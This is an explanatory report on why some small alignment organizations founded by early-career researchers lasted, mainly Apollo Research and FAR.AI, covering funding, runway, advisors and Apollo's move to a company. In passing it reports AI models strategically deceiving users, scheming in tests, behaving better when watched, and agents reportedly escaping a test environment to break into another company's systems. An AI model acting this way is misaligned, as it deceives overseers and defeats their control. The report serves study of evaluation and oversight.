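# Alignment organizations founded by early-career researchers: why some lasted and others closed

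## Who founds these organizations, and what counts as lasting

AI alignment is research on getting artificial intelligence systems to do what people intend, including systems that may become more capable than the people supervising them. Much of the work happens inside the companies that build the largest models. The rest happens at universities, in government institutes and in small independent organizations that rely mostly on donations.

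Since about 2021, researchers who had never run an institution have founded a number of small alignment organizations. Apollo Research and FAR.AI kept growing for years. Timaeus grew and then joined a larger body in 2026, and several others closed within a year or two of starting. These outcomes might differ because of the advice the founders received, how their funding arrived, how narrow a problem they began with, or whether they hired experienced people early. Differences among the founders might also matter, as some knew more about research than "early-career" suggests.

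### Why newcomers start groups

In *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, argued for an exception to the usual rule in science that researchers spend years in other people's laboratories before opening their own. He thought the rule was sensible, but existing organizations were rejecting applicants he considered perfectly employable. He guessed that there were between two and twenty capable people for every place, though he had no firm method for the figure and said that having just founded a group biased him.

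In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs the MATS programme pairing new alignment researchers with established mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They said the field was short of senior people. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality drops, so organizations wait for recruits who need almost no supervision, even when they have the money to hire others. These are interviewees' impressions, not a count of the shortage. The number of new people entering the field is easier to estimate. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Weronika Zurek expected between 2,000 and 2,500 people to finish AI safety fellowships in 2026.

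Senior researchers could found the missing organizations, but according to Hobbhahn they rarely do, because the big AI companies hire them first. In a 2023 funding application on the donation platform Manifund, Apollo Research said its salaries were between a half and a tenth of those at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, and quoted £250,000 to £420,000 before equity for a software engineer at Anthropic in London. An early-career researcher without such an offer gives up much less by starting an organization.

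The other route for a newcomer is a personal grant to do research alone. In a 2023 example from Manifund, $25,000 paid for six months of work by Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher. After six months, a researcher in this position has to apply again. Apollo Research complained that talented people jump "from independent grant to independent grant" and cannot plan, and that this drives away people with families, who often have the most experience. A group can offer a contract, a pension, a visa and colleagues.

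People disagree about whether newcomers should respond by founding organizations. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that the field gives founders too little status. One reader replied that urging young people to found organizations would, by default, produce loosely safety-related products for sale to the big AI companies. This reader also wanted more organizations, but wanted their founders first to publish their strategic thinking or spend a long time under a mentor who had done so. Kidd was more optimistic. *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (January 2026), from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, lists founders, research managers and executives among the people the field lacks. But 80,000 Hours drew up the list after talking to Kidd, so it offers little independent support for his view. Zurek looked for systematic data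 on whether founders are scarce and found none.

### Early-career, durable and closed

From here on, "early-career founder" means someone who, at the time of founding, had not led a research organization and was a student, a recent graduate or less than about five years into research.

A founder who has just finished a PhD is a borderline case. She qualifies as a recent graduate, but she may have five or six years of research behind her, with published papers and a few students she has supervised. She has probably never set a budget, run a hiring round or dismissed anyone. The definition includes her because running an institution is new to her, and most of the proposed explanations concern how a newcomer makes up for that inexperience. The drawback of including her is that an organization may survive because of her research experience while an advisor gets the credit.

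Comments from two of Apollo Research's donors show that Hobbhahn was both a recent trainee and already a contributor to the field. Evan Hubinger, explaining his donation under Apollo's application, mentioned that he had mentored Hobbhahn at MATS. Tristan Hume, who also donated, wrote that work by Hobbhahn and his colleague Lee Sharkey had contributed significantly to Anthropic's research in interpretability, the study of how a neural network computes its outputs.

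An organization is durable if it still pays staff to do alignment work at least three years after its founding. It has closed if it has stopped operating and no successor has kept its staff and continued its work. An organization that is still running but is less than three years old is neither durable nor closed.

Timaeus shows why a merger that carries on the staff and the research counts as a separate outcome, neither "durable" nor "closed". Timaeus applied singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn, to alignment. It received its first grant in August 2023 and would have reached three years in August 2026. In 2026 its founders, Jesse Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden, joined the founding team of Resolution, a new nonprofit under Geoffrey Irving, until then chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. Timaeus's head of research and other researchers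 also joined. Counting organizations by name would show Timaeus disappearing at about three years, even though its people continued their work in a larger organization.

### How the money usually arrives

A new group typically receives a small grant, finds a fiscal sponsor, receives its first large grant from an institution, and forms its own legal entity, though the order varies.

The small grant is often a regrant. In regranting, a funder gives chosen individuals a budget to grant on their own judgement, which is quicker than using a committee and lets them back researchers they know. Manifund has run such a scheme for AI safety every year since 2023, and in 2025 its 13 regrantors gave away $2 million. Four regrantors supplied the $143,000 that started Timaeus.

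A group a few weeks old usually has no legal entity to receive that money. A fiscal sponsor, which is an established charity, can receive grants, employ staff and keep accounts on the group's behalf. While Rethink Priorities, a research charity, sponsored Apollo Research, donors to Apollo paid Rethink Priorities, which then assigned the whole sum to the project. Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects* lists services including payroll, tax, visa applications and complete hiring rounds. The charity's fees for new projects typically start at 14%. If that percentage applies to income, a project raising $500,000 would pay $70,000, about a third of what Apollo spent on one researcher in a year. The founders also lose some freedom, because the sponsor is legally responsible for what the project does. Places are limited too. By the end of 2025, Rethink Priorities had received 195 expressions of interest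 and supported 15 projects.

Two funders matter most at the institutional stage. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, and Zurek thinks it probably supplies well over half of the field's philanthropic money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a recurring grant round financed mainly by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. FAR.AI listed both among its principal supporters, along with Schmidt Sciences, in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Grants at this stage can be much larger than earlier ones. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists $1,557,000 for Timaeus's operating expenses, nearly eleven times what the four regrantors had given.

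Apollo's funding came in a different order. It already had about $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF when Manifund's regrantors added $335,000 in the second half of 2023.

Finally, founders set up a legal entity, which may be a charity or a company. Some choose a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter requires its directors to weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Unlike a charity, a PBC can sell shares to investors. In its 2023 application, Apollo Research planned to become a PBC within a year so that it could grow faster and draw on more kinds of funder. One of its donors, Marcus Abramovitch, would have preferred a nonprofit to a company selling audits. Apollo's Hobbhahn acknowledged that an organization that takes venture capital must eventually make a product and becomes less likely to receive donations.

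Funding has grown a great deal since those organizations began. Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It now looks for would-be founders through a programme called Project Tailwind. Founders who receive the programme's earliest tier of funding can apply to Coefficient Giving for the next tier within three months if an idea is working. Resolution went from first conversation to confirmed grant in six weeks, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Of that sum, $108 million is firm and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Irving had led research teams for years, so few newcomers could expect the same treatment. Resolution also has no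 current plans to recruit researchers who still need substantial mentorship, so the new money does not automatically reach the people who have been founding small groups. Still, funding conditions were very different for an organization that ran out of money in 2023 than for one that did so in 2026.

### Runway

Runway is the number of months an organization can pay its costs from money already in hand. The sum is simple:

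runway in months = 12 × money in hand ÷ (number of staff × yearly cost per person)

A team of seven would cost $1.4 million a year at $200,000 a person for salary, computing, office and insurance. With $2 million in hand, it could operate for about 17 months. Hiring three more people would raise the yearly cost to $2 million and shorten that to 12 months.

These numbers are close to Apollo Research's in mid-2023. Apollo had six technical staff and a chief operating officer, and estimated costs at $200,000 per person. It had raised about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, about $500,000 from SFF and less than $200,000 from others. But Apollo said this would last its existing team roughly one year, well short of 17 months. Part of the gap may come from the cost per person, which Apollo elsewhere put at $150,000 to $250,000. At the top of that range, the money would last seven people under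 14 months. It would last eight people, the number Manifund gives for Apollo at its launch, 12 months. A founder who budgets on the middle of the range can therefore run out of money several months earlier than planned, even without making a mistake.

Hiring also takes time, and most of Apollo Research's hiring rounds took three months from advertisement to first day. If the three extra people in the example start after three months, the money lasts almost 13 months, with slightly less than ten remaining when they arrive. Apollo told its donors that it wanted more than ten months of runway because experienced people hesitate to join an organization with less. So a group can have enough money to pay a senior manager and still be unable to recruit one.

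### Four explanations and what would count against them

None of the four explanations claims to hold without exception. One contrary case weakens an explanation; several would sink it.

One possible explanation, the first considered here, is that the organizations that lasted had an official advisor. This is a named senior person who has agreed to meet the organization regularly, not an expert the founders call when something goes wrong. The advisor would catch mistakes that a newcomer cannot see. Closed organizations that had an active official advisor would count against this explanation. So would survivors that found their advisors only after becoming well known, because their success attracted the advisors.

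Funding structure covers the number of funders, the length of their commitments and whether the money comes in stages or all at once. The hypothesis is that several funders and a long runway help an organization survive a bad year. A group that closed with ample money, or lasted for years on short grants from one source, would count against this.

A narrow focus means starting with a single research agenda, the questions and methods an organization has committed to. A small team that works on one thing should produce results sooner, which gives funders something to judge. Organizations that lasted despite running several programmes from the start would be evidence against the idea that focus helps organizations last, as would organizations that closed despite keeping to one problem. Hobbhahn's advice to founders already fits poorly with this idea, because he thought a new group could spend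 its first year or so replicating and extending other people's work and find its own agenda later.

The fourth explanation is that lasting organizations were early to hire people who had managed staff or built an organization before. Apollo Research started with a chief operating officer who had spent more than 15 years in growing companies and had expanded teams to over 75 people. The explanation is weaker if closed organizations also had someone like this in their first year, or if surviving ones grew large without one.

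The four factors will be hard to separate because they tend to occur together. A long runway makes it easier to hire experienced staff, and a well-regarded founder may attract advisors, funders and staff. In that case, the founder's record explains more than any of the four factors does. The most informative cases are organizations that had some of the factors but not others, such as one with millions of dollars and nobody who had managed a team.

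### Which organizations have a record

This report covers organizations whose founders or donors publicly described what happened. Manifund's project pages are especially useful because they keep the original request, the donors' reasons and reservations, and the founders' replies. In 2023, Hubinger worried on Apollo Research's page that the group might be growing too quickly, and Apollo replied with six reasons why growing too slowly was the bigger risk. Both wrote before anyone knew the outcome, so their reasoning is more useful here than a later recollection would be.

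Accounts written afterwards need more care. Manifund calculated in 2026 that its $143,000 for Timaeus had grown 53-fold, to $7.6 million, treating later grants as growth in the value of an investment. That measures fundraising, not research, and the figure appears in an appeal for donations that picks out Manifund's best early grants. Founders who explain a closure also have reputations to protect. And a group that spent one private donor's money and then stopped, without announcing its start or its closure, would not appear among the cases.

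## Apollo Research: from a sponsored project to a company

Apollo Research tests AI models for signs that they are deceiving the people in charge of them. It launched in London on 29 May 2023 and was still hiring in September 2026, so it counts as durable. It published a list of its mistakes after one year and reviewed them again after eighteen months. It was asking for donations both times, so it had some reason to keep quiet about them.

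### The people who started it

Apollo's launch post, *Announcing Apollo Research* (2023), named eight starting members. Marius Hobbhahn was chief executive, Lee Sharkey led research and strategy, and Chris Akin was chief operating officer. Lucius Bushnaq, Mikita Balesni and Jérémy Scheurer were research scientists, and Dan Braun was lead engineer. Beren Millidge started with the group but later left on good terms.

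Hobbhahn and Sharkey had both published research that other people were using. Hobbhahn had written about double descent, a pattern in which a model's errors on new data fall, rise and then fall again as the model grows. Sharkey had worked on superposition, in which a neural network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Tristan Hume praised this work in his comment on *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, Apollo's application on Manifund.

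Apollo told its Manifund donors that all six of its technical staff had done alignment research, that several had supervised others and that many had already worked together. Its launch post did not name their previous employers, so it does not show how many came from Conjecture, another London alignment company. Still, the team were practising researchers with an agreed plan, which put them well ahead of a student founding an organization alone.

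Akin was the experienced manager on the team. Apollo described his record in its Manifund application, written before the end of July, so he had joined within about two months of the launch. The launch post also names him, but Apollo edited the post after publishing it, so this does not prove that he started on the first day.

When Apollo launched, it had not chosen a legal structure and expected to leave Rethink Priorities, its fiscal sponsor, after six to twelve months. It announced the move more than two and a half years later.

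### Where the first money came from

At first Apollo told Manifund's donors that it could not publish a detailed list of its funders. Austin Chen of Manifund asked for at least a total, and Apollo got permission from its two largest funders to disclose their amounts. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) lists the exact figure for the largest grant.

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
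| Open Philanthropy, June 2023 | $1,535,480 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | about $500,000 |
| Smaller funders | under $200,000 in total |
| Manifund regrantors | $335,000 |

The total is between $2.4 million and $2.6 million. The final total may have been higher, because the SFF figure covered only early "speculation grants" and the fund's main round was still open.

Open Philanthropy provided roughly 60% of this. At Apollo's budget of $200,000 a person, the rest would have paid for a team of seven for seven to nine months. Apollo had several funders from the beginning, but it could not have operated for a year without the largest one.

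Having several funders also slowed things down. According to Apollo, some funders assumed that someone else had already covered its whole funding gap, and others offered less because they expected others to offer more. Marcus Abramovitch, one of the Manifund donors, did not understand why Open Philanthropy and SFF did not pay for everything. He guessed that they feared creating another company that would speed up AI development, or wanted to save their money for other things. Apollo answered that it did not train models, so becoming such a company would take a lot of effort.

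Apollo asked Manifund for about $600,000 to hire three researchers and engineers and received a little over half. It complained that running a research group was expensive and compared itself with Redwood Research, which it said had started with $10 million.

### The warning about growth

In the launch post, Apollo called its starting team "unusually large" and thought it wise to consolidate for a few months before growing. Six days later it changed its hiring plans and raised its estimate of how much extra money it could use from $4–6 million to $7–10 million. By July it wanted three more technical staff to start by early autumn.

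Evan Hubinger gave $100,000 despite having doubts. He and Hume had agreed to give $300,000 between them, and Hume paid more because he was keener on Apollo relative to his other options. Hubinger wrote that if he were designing a new alignment organization, its agenda would look much like Apollo's. He had mentored Hobbhahn, so he knew him personally but was not impartial.

Besides the pace of hiring, Hubinger worried that a small group might struggle to get access to the most advanced models, which would slow its research. This would matter more if Apollo's recruits would otherwise have worked on safety at the large AI companies, where they would have had access.

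Other commenters on the application shared the worry about growth. Anton Makiievskyi said it was his biggest concern, but that he could judge it only by deferring to people with similar experience. Chen, playing devil's advocate against the grant, said that good people are hard to find and harder to manage, though he was not sure that this lesson from technology start-ups applied to research.

Apollo replied that growing too slowly was the greater risk in its case. It said it had plenty of ideas and lacked only people to run experiments. It added that the team already worked well together, that several members had managed others, and that good candidates were available and easy to train. It also thought time was short, since evaluation companies with no interest in catastrophic risk would soon appear. And it argued that it could stop hiring after any round, whereas a group that was short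 of people could not find them quickly.

Apollo then grew from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months, reaching the low end of the 15 to 30 it had told donors to expect by June 2024 if it had the money. In *The First Year of Apollo Research* (2024), it said that new employees were typically ready to contribute to its main projects within one or two weeks, and that its spending for the last two full quarters had come within 2% of its budget. These are Apollo's own reports, but they suggest that it absorbed its new staff without losing control of its costs.

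Some of Apollo's reply to the donors now looks less accurate. It had said it was short of people to run experiments, not of ideas. A year later it reported that two of its largest projects had been too ambitious, and extra staff would not have fixed that. It had also said it had enough people who could manage, but its leaders then spent much of their time raising money. Apollo ran into trouble in its first year, but rapid hiring doesn't seem to have been the cause.

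### What Apollo got wrong in its first year

For the UK government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Apollo built a demonstration of a language model strategically deceiving its user under pressure. By May 2024, the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, had hired Apollo to develop tests for deception, and Apollo had looked for weaknesses in an OpenAI service for customizing models before the service launched. Apollo had also received money from seven philanthropic sources and had two commercial contracts.

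The first mistake Apollo described publicly was keeping its interpretability research private for its first six months. It had feared that publishing would help others build more powerful models. But the secrecy also prevented outsiders from criticizing the work, which was a greater loss than Apollo had expected. Apollo remained unsure whether the decision had been wrong given what it knew at the time.

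It also took on projects that were too large. In one, it tried to invent a new interpretability framework and a technique to go with it in about nine months. The parts were difficult to check separately, so the team waited a long time to learn whether they worked together. The team also tried the method on large models before it was sure the method worked on small ones. The results were mostly negative, though Apollo still thought the theory was useful.

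The other oversized project was a "model organism", a model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study how the misbehaviour arises. Apollo wanted to show the whole process by which a model rewarded only for results could become deceptive. It later narrowed the project to a small part of the original question. Apollo still defended ambitious projects but said it would reduce their scope sooner when they proved too hard.

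Apollo had no official advisors for its first nine months. Its staff regularly talked to experts informally, but Apollo came to see the lack of official advisors as a mistake because a formal arrangement would have brought more detailed feedback. By April 2024 it was meeting regularly with three advisors: Tom McGrath, an interpretability researcher; Owain Evans, whose research group had worked with Apollo on a test of how much models know about their own situation; and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher.

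Apollo had raised over $2 million and presented its work at the summit before it had any official advisor, so advisors cannot explain how it survived its first nine months. Earlier advice might still have saved it time, since an experienced outsider could well have questioned a plan to invent a new framework in nine months. Apollo said in May 2024 that it was already benefiting from its advisors' advice, but it had reported having them only a month or so before.

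Fundraising took far more of the leaders' time than they had expected, so they did less research. Because money was short, Apollo also could not promise jobs quickly enough or match what companies paid. Some of the people it wanted to hire or keep took jobs in industry as a result.

By December 2024, Apollo said it had dealt with most of these problems. Its *18-month update* (2024) reported that it was sharing work earlier, had reduced the scope of its projects and found its regular calls with advisors very helpful. It had hired five more full-time staff in six months, all of them its first choices. Fundraising was the one problem it could not solve, and it was still taking Apollo's leaders away from research and management.

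Apollo's runway had averaged nine months since the previous update, short of the ten or more it had wanted in 2023. It now aimed never to fall below six months, and wanted philanthropic funders to commit at least $1 million each on a recurring basis. Open Philanthropy followed its first grant with $2,178,700 for general support, bringing the two grants to about $3.7 million. Apollo survived its first eighteen months without a long runway, but it had to keep raising money, which took time its leaders wanted to spend on other work.

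### Scheming takes over, and interpretability disappears

Apollo described its original approach as "narrow and deep". It said it would concentrate on deception, whereas ARC Evals, now called METR, was testing models for a wider range of dangerous abilities.

Apollo's approach was narrow in subject, but its launch plan covered two lines of interpretability research, a large set of behavioural tests, audits of AI companies' models and advice to governments. Apollo wanted to combine interpretability with behavioural tests because it expected that sufficiently capable models would eventually pass any such test while hiding their aims, so evaluators would also need to examine what was happening inside the model. Interpretability was not yet good enough for this, so Apollo planned to develop it separately until the two could be joined.

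During 2024 the evaluations team concentrated on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The team organized the work around safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Apollo considered three such arguments. A developer could show that its model was incapable of the reasoning that scheming requires. If that failed, the developer could show that the model could not do serious harm by scheming. If that also failed, the developer could show that safeguards would hold even if the model schemed competently.

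Apollo's tests soon ruled out the first argument as a general defence by showing that several of the most advanced models could scheme when their instructions and circumstances gave them reason to. Apollo had tested OpenAI's o1 before release, and its findings appeared alongside OpenAI's safety documentation. Apollo then planned to test whether models could sabotage AI research, and to move on to safeguards from about the second quarter of 2025.

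The interpretability team was still active in December 2024 and hoped to grow. It was developing a way to break a neural network's parameters into a minimal set of simple subnetworks, so that researchers could see the mechanisms producing the network's behaviour. The team had tried this only on small artificial examples, with some encouraging results. It was also testing simple detectors for deception in a model's internal activity. Early results suggested that these could be one layer of defence but were not reliable enough to use alone. In a third project, Sharkey was preparing a plan for a large donor that wanted to support the whole field.

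Apollo believed a major interpretability group should exist outside the AI companies, with ideas less tied to the companies' own, and wanted to become that group. It was looking for a large funder to support this.

Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) described teams for scheming research, monitoring and governance, but no longer listed an interpretability team. Sharkey had signed the December 2024 update as chief strategy officer. In November 2026, Apollo Research's *About Apollo* marked only Hobbhahn, Akin and Charlotte Stix, the head of governance, as leadership.

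The team therefore ended between December 2024 and May 2026. Apollo gave no date or reason in that update or when it announced that January that it was becoming a company. The surrounding facts suggest two possible reasons, but both are guesses. Apollo may have lacked the money, since the team's plans depended on a large funder at a time when Apollo was struggling to find long-term support. It may also have been swayed by the research results, since the behavioural tests had brought it press coverage and work with the leading AI companies, while its most ambitious interpretability project had mostly failed.

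By May 2026 Apollo's first priority was what it calls the "science of scheming", and the tests that had made it known came second. It wanted to know whether future models will have unintended preferences by default, and whether training will fail to remove them. It reasoned that testing today's model reveals little about the next one, so researchers need to study how behaviour changes as training changes. It was particularly concerned that reinforcement learning on long tasks, which rewards a model for results, might encourage subtle deception and rule-breaking. It was also concerned that models increasingly reason about whether someone is watching, and appear better behaved when they do.

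Apollo's history gives limited support to the idea that a narrow focus helps an organization last. It has worked on the same problem throughout, which probably made it the obvious group for AI companies to call when they began to worry about scheming. But it worked on interpretability, evaluations and governance at the same time for at least its first eighteen months, and dropped interpretability only after the organization was well established. It has since added a commercial product.

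### Becoming a company

Apollo took much longer to become a PBC than the year it had planned. In late 2024, it instead obtained US nonprofit status for the Apollo Research AI Foundation and said it would leave Rethink Priorities in the next quarter to gain independence, save money and design its own governance. On 20 January 2026, it announced in *Apollo Research is becoming a PBC* (2026) that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a company.

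Apollo's main reason for becoming a PBC was demand. It said the market for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and a nonprofit would struggle to serve it at scale. It also argued that safety research and tools were far behind what was needed, and that it could grow more easily as a PBC. In the longer run, it expected AI safety to become a large market and wanted to help shape it.

The investment firm 50Y led the seed round, a company's first substantial sale of shares. Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, Common Metal, SAIF, Ocean Investment and Progress Fund also invested, as did the individuals Srikar Varadaraj, Sarah Meyohas and Bryan Johnson. Apollo said investors had offered more than it was seeking but did not give the size of the round, which Manifund estimates at about $20 million.

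The money was to pay for a separate product team. Its product, Watcher, supervises coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software with little human involvement. A customer's security staff set limits on what the agents may do. One part of Watcher blocks or redirects an agent that breaks those limits, and another keeps a record so engineers can investigate failures. Watcher targets problems ranging from agents leaking passwords to agents trying to escape supervision. Apollo plans to use what it learns from customers to improve its monitoring research.

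The new company also needed the research that the nonprofit had produced with donated money. Giving it away would have handed donors' property to shareholders, so Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property, and the company bought it at that price. Apollo published neither the price nor the firm's name, so outsiders cannot tell whether the nonprofit received a fair price. The nonprofit was to spend its remaining money on its original mission, perhaps by supporting other evaluators or research on scheming, but Apollo had not settled the details.

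To protect its purpose, Apollo reserved some board seats for "mission directors", who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The third seat is a mission seat, and the sixth will be too if the board grows to that size. The first mission director is Kokotajlo, one of the official advisors from 2024. He already knew the organization well, which should help him notice a change of direction, but his earlier role also makes him less of an outsider.

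Mission directors will hold a third of the votes whether the board has three members or six, so the other directors could outvote them unless they have a veto. Apollo did not mention a veto in its announcement, but it said it was still working on further safeguards.

In 2023 Apollo had been openly worried about taking this route. It wrote that philanthropic or public money would ideally cover all its costs, because its financial incentives would then match its safety goals. It was unsure whether reducing catastrophic risk was fully compatible with making a profit, and thought that trying to maximize profit from audits or interpretability tools would create "obvious perverse incentives". Whether it became a company would depend on how much philanthropic money was available and whether it could find a product that both sold and improved safety.

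By 2026 Apollo had a product in mind and had spent much of the previous two and a half years complaining about fundraising. But philanthropic money was becoming more plentiful just as Apollo became a company. Coefficient Giving had roughly doubled its commitments in 2025. In its January announcement, Apollo stressed market demand and the scale of the problem, and did not blame donors. It had been open since its launch about the possibility of this change, and said it had told its philanthropic funders the same.

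Apollo's size helps explain the decision. Its 2026 job advertisement, *Expression Of Interest*, put the London team at about 35, and three more people were working in San Francisco in May. At the 2023 budget of $200,000 a person, 38 people would cost $7.6 million a year, about twice the total of Open Philanthropy's two grants, and Apollo had been trying to raise salaries since 2023. It aimed to have more than ten people in San Francisco by the end of 2026 and planned to open an office in Washington in June. In September it was hiring for Watcher, monitoring research and security in both London and San Francisco.

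Apollo now has money from investors and income from AI companies and governments, and it may also earn money from selling Watcher. Philanthropy still funds some of its governance work and research. Apollo has not published how much comes from each source, so it is impossible to say how badly losing one large customer would hurt it.

### Testing the companies it depends on

An evaluator that sells to the companies it tests may soften a finding to keep a customer. If it also sells monitoring software, it benefits when customers believe that AI agents are dangerous. Apollo published norms on conflicts of interest in November 2025, two months before announcing the change, and keeps its product team separate from its research.

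Even an evaluator funded entirely by donations would depend on AI companies for access to their unreleased models. Hubinger foresaw this in 2023, but Apollo had less trouble getting access than he feared. By the end of 2024 it was working with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and starting partnerships with Amazon and Microsoft. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, a joint study from September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo found behaviour consistent with scheming in controlled tests of several companies' models and tried an early method of reducing it.

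The limits of such access became a public issue in 2026. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity exercise and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems.

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo argued that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and many risks depend on the company's own procedures. Apollo wanted evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees. A day later, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it warned that such schemes "may not amount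 to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies paid little attention to the evaluators' findings.

On 16 November OpenAI chose Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce for the programme described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether training rewards models for undermining the safeguards on them or their successors, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it occurs in OpenAI's internal use of its models, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice it. Goodfire, a specialist company, will do the programme's interpretability research, a role Apollo might once have wanted.

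The access goes well beyond testing a finished model. Apollo can examine relevant code and training data, see records of training runs and question versions of a model from partway through its training. But according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), this covers only the models, periods and questions that the two organizations have agreed on. OpenAI may withhold material because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

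The rules on talking to staff are tighter. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reported that Apollo can suggest names. If another employee approaches them, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, criticized this in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), saying that conversations with employees show evaluators what they are missing. She also noted that none of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

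The critics included Balesni, one of Apollo's eight starting members, who had since worked at OpenAI and left. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quoted him in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Balesni said that in the week he left OpenAI, he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they had to, when Altman had already promised them employee-like access. Mowshowitz thought the four groups were good choices and the projects worthwhile, but he said the terms fell far short of Altman's promise and none of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

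This criticism is strong, because Apollo accepted much less than it had asked for seven weeks earlier. But Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step, and with fewer than 50 people it could do little to make OpenAI offer more. Refusing would have upheld its principles but left it with less information about the models it wanted to study.

Apollo won the right to describe the restrictions placed on it. It will publish two reports, one on training and the other on evaluations, internal use and detection. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. It cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Both reports are also due to list the questions Apollo could not assess.

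## FAR.AI: a broad programme from the start

FAR.AI is a Californian nonprofit that does its own AI safety research and runs workshops, a shared office and grant programmes for other people in the field. It was still publishing research in June 2026, four years after its launch, so it counts as durable. Unlike Apollo, which dropped a line of research as it grew, FAR.AI kept adding activities.

### Who founded it

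FAR.AI calls Adam Gleave and Karl Berzins its co-founders and dates its start to July 2022. But *Introducing the Fund for Alignment Research (We're hiring!)* (Gleave, 2022), which presented the organization under its original name on 6 July 2022, listed four leaders and did not mention Berzins. The four were Ethan Perez, who had just finished a PhD at New York University; Gleave and Scott Emmons, who were PhD candidates at the University of California, Berkeley; and Claudia Shi, who was a PhD candidate at Columbia.

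The Fund began work some months before it introduced itself to the public in July 2022. Open Philanthropy gave it $425,800 so that Perez could hire and supervise four engineers to study misalignment in language models. When Open Philanthropy added $463,693 for Perez's projects, it dated its earlier support to October 2021. By July 2022 the Fund had the equivalent of six full-time staff, according to its job advertisement *Operations Manager* (2022).

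Gleave had started his PhD in 2017 under Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor known for his work on keeping AI systems under human control. Before that he spent most of a year at a hedge fund. His CV also lists two internships at DeepMind. In 2019 he worked with Jan Leike on comparing reward functions, which score how well an AI system is doing. In 2021 he worked with Geoffrey Irving, who later founded Resolution, on how uncertain such scores are when a language model produces them.

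His CV also says that he was a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports work on risks to humanity's future, from February 2020 to January 2022. By his account, he served on a committee with three to five others, and together they directed more than $6 million in grants. He left in the same month that his CV gives for co-founding FAR.AI.

Gleave counts as an early-career founder because he was still a student and had not led a research organization, but "little prior leadership experience" understates his preparation. He had spent two years judging research proposals, so he knew what a funder looks for. He had held a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, later one of FAR.AI's main funders. He also helped maintain widely used research software and had supervised students, two of whom later became research engineers at FAR.AI.

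Berzins was a senior figure from early on, but it is unclear whether he had managed an organization before. In 2023 he earned $167,857 and Gleave earned $150,056, according to Lucido Data's *FAR AI INC*, which summarizes that year's tax filing. He was chief operating officer by 2024 and president by 2026.

### Engineers for other people's research

The founders had noticed that many academics and independent researchers wanted more collaborators but had no easy way to hire them. Capable people who wanted to work on AI safety could not find a first job. The Fund would employ those people and assign them to established researchers' projects.

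The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) already did something similar for university laboratories. *Introducing the Fund for Alignment Research* described the difference as "operations as a service" at BERI and "a technical team as a service" at the Fund. BERI mostly hired people its partners had asked for, whereas the Fund would recruit, train and manage its own engineers. If too many researchers wanted them, the Fund would favour the research it found most promising.

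The Fund offered engineers contracts of 6 to 12 months at $50 to $100 an hour. Researchers paid nothing at first because general donations covered the cost, but the Fund planned to charge heavy users what the work cost. Its four leaders were also its main clients, so it was more a way for four young researchers to have more staff than a PhD student normally gets than a neutral agency. It was also trying out the arrangement with the laboratories of Jacob Steinhardt at Berkeley and David Krueger at Cambridge.

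FAR.AI later described its purpose as doing research that requires too many resources for universities and is not ready for industry to commercialize. A doctoral student can rarely employ several engineers for a year, and a company has little reason to pay for work that will not produce something to sell.

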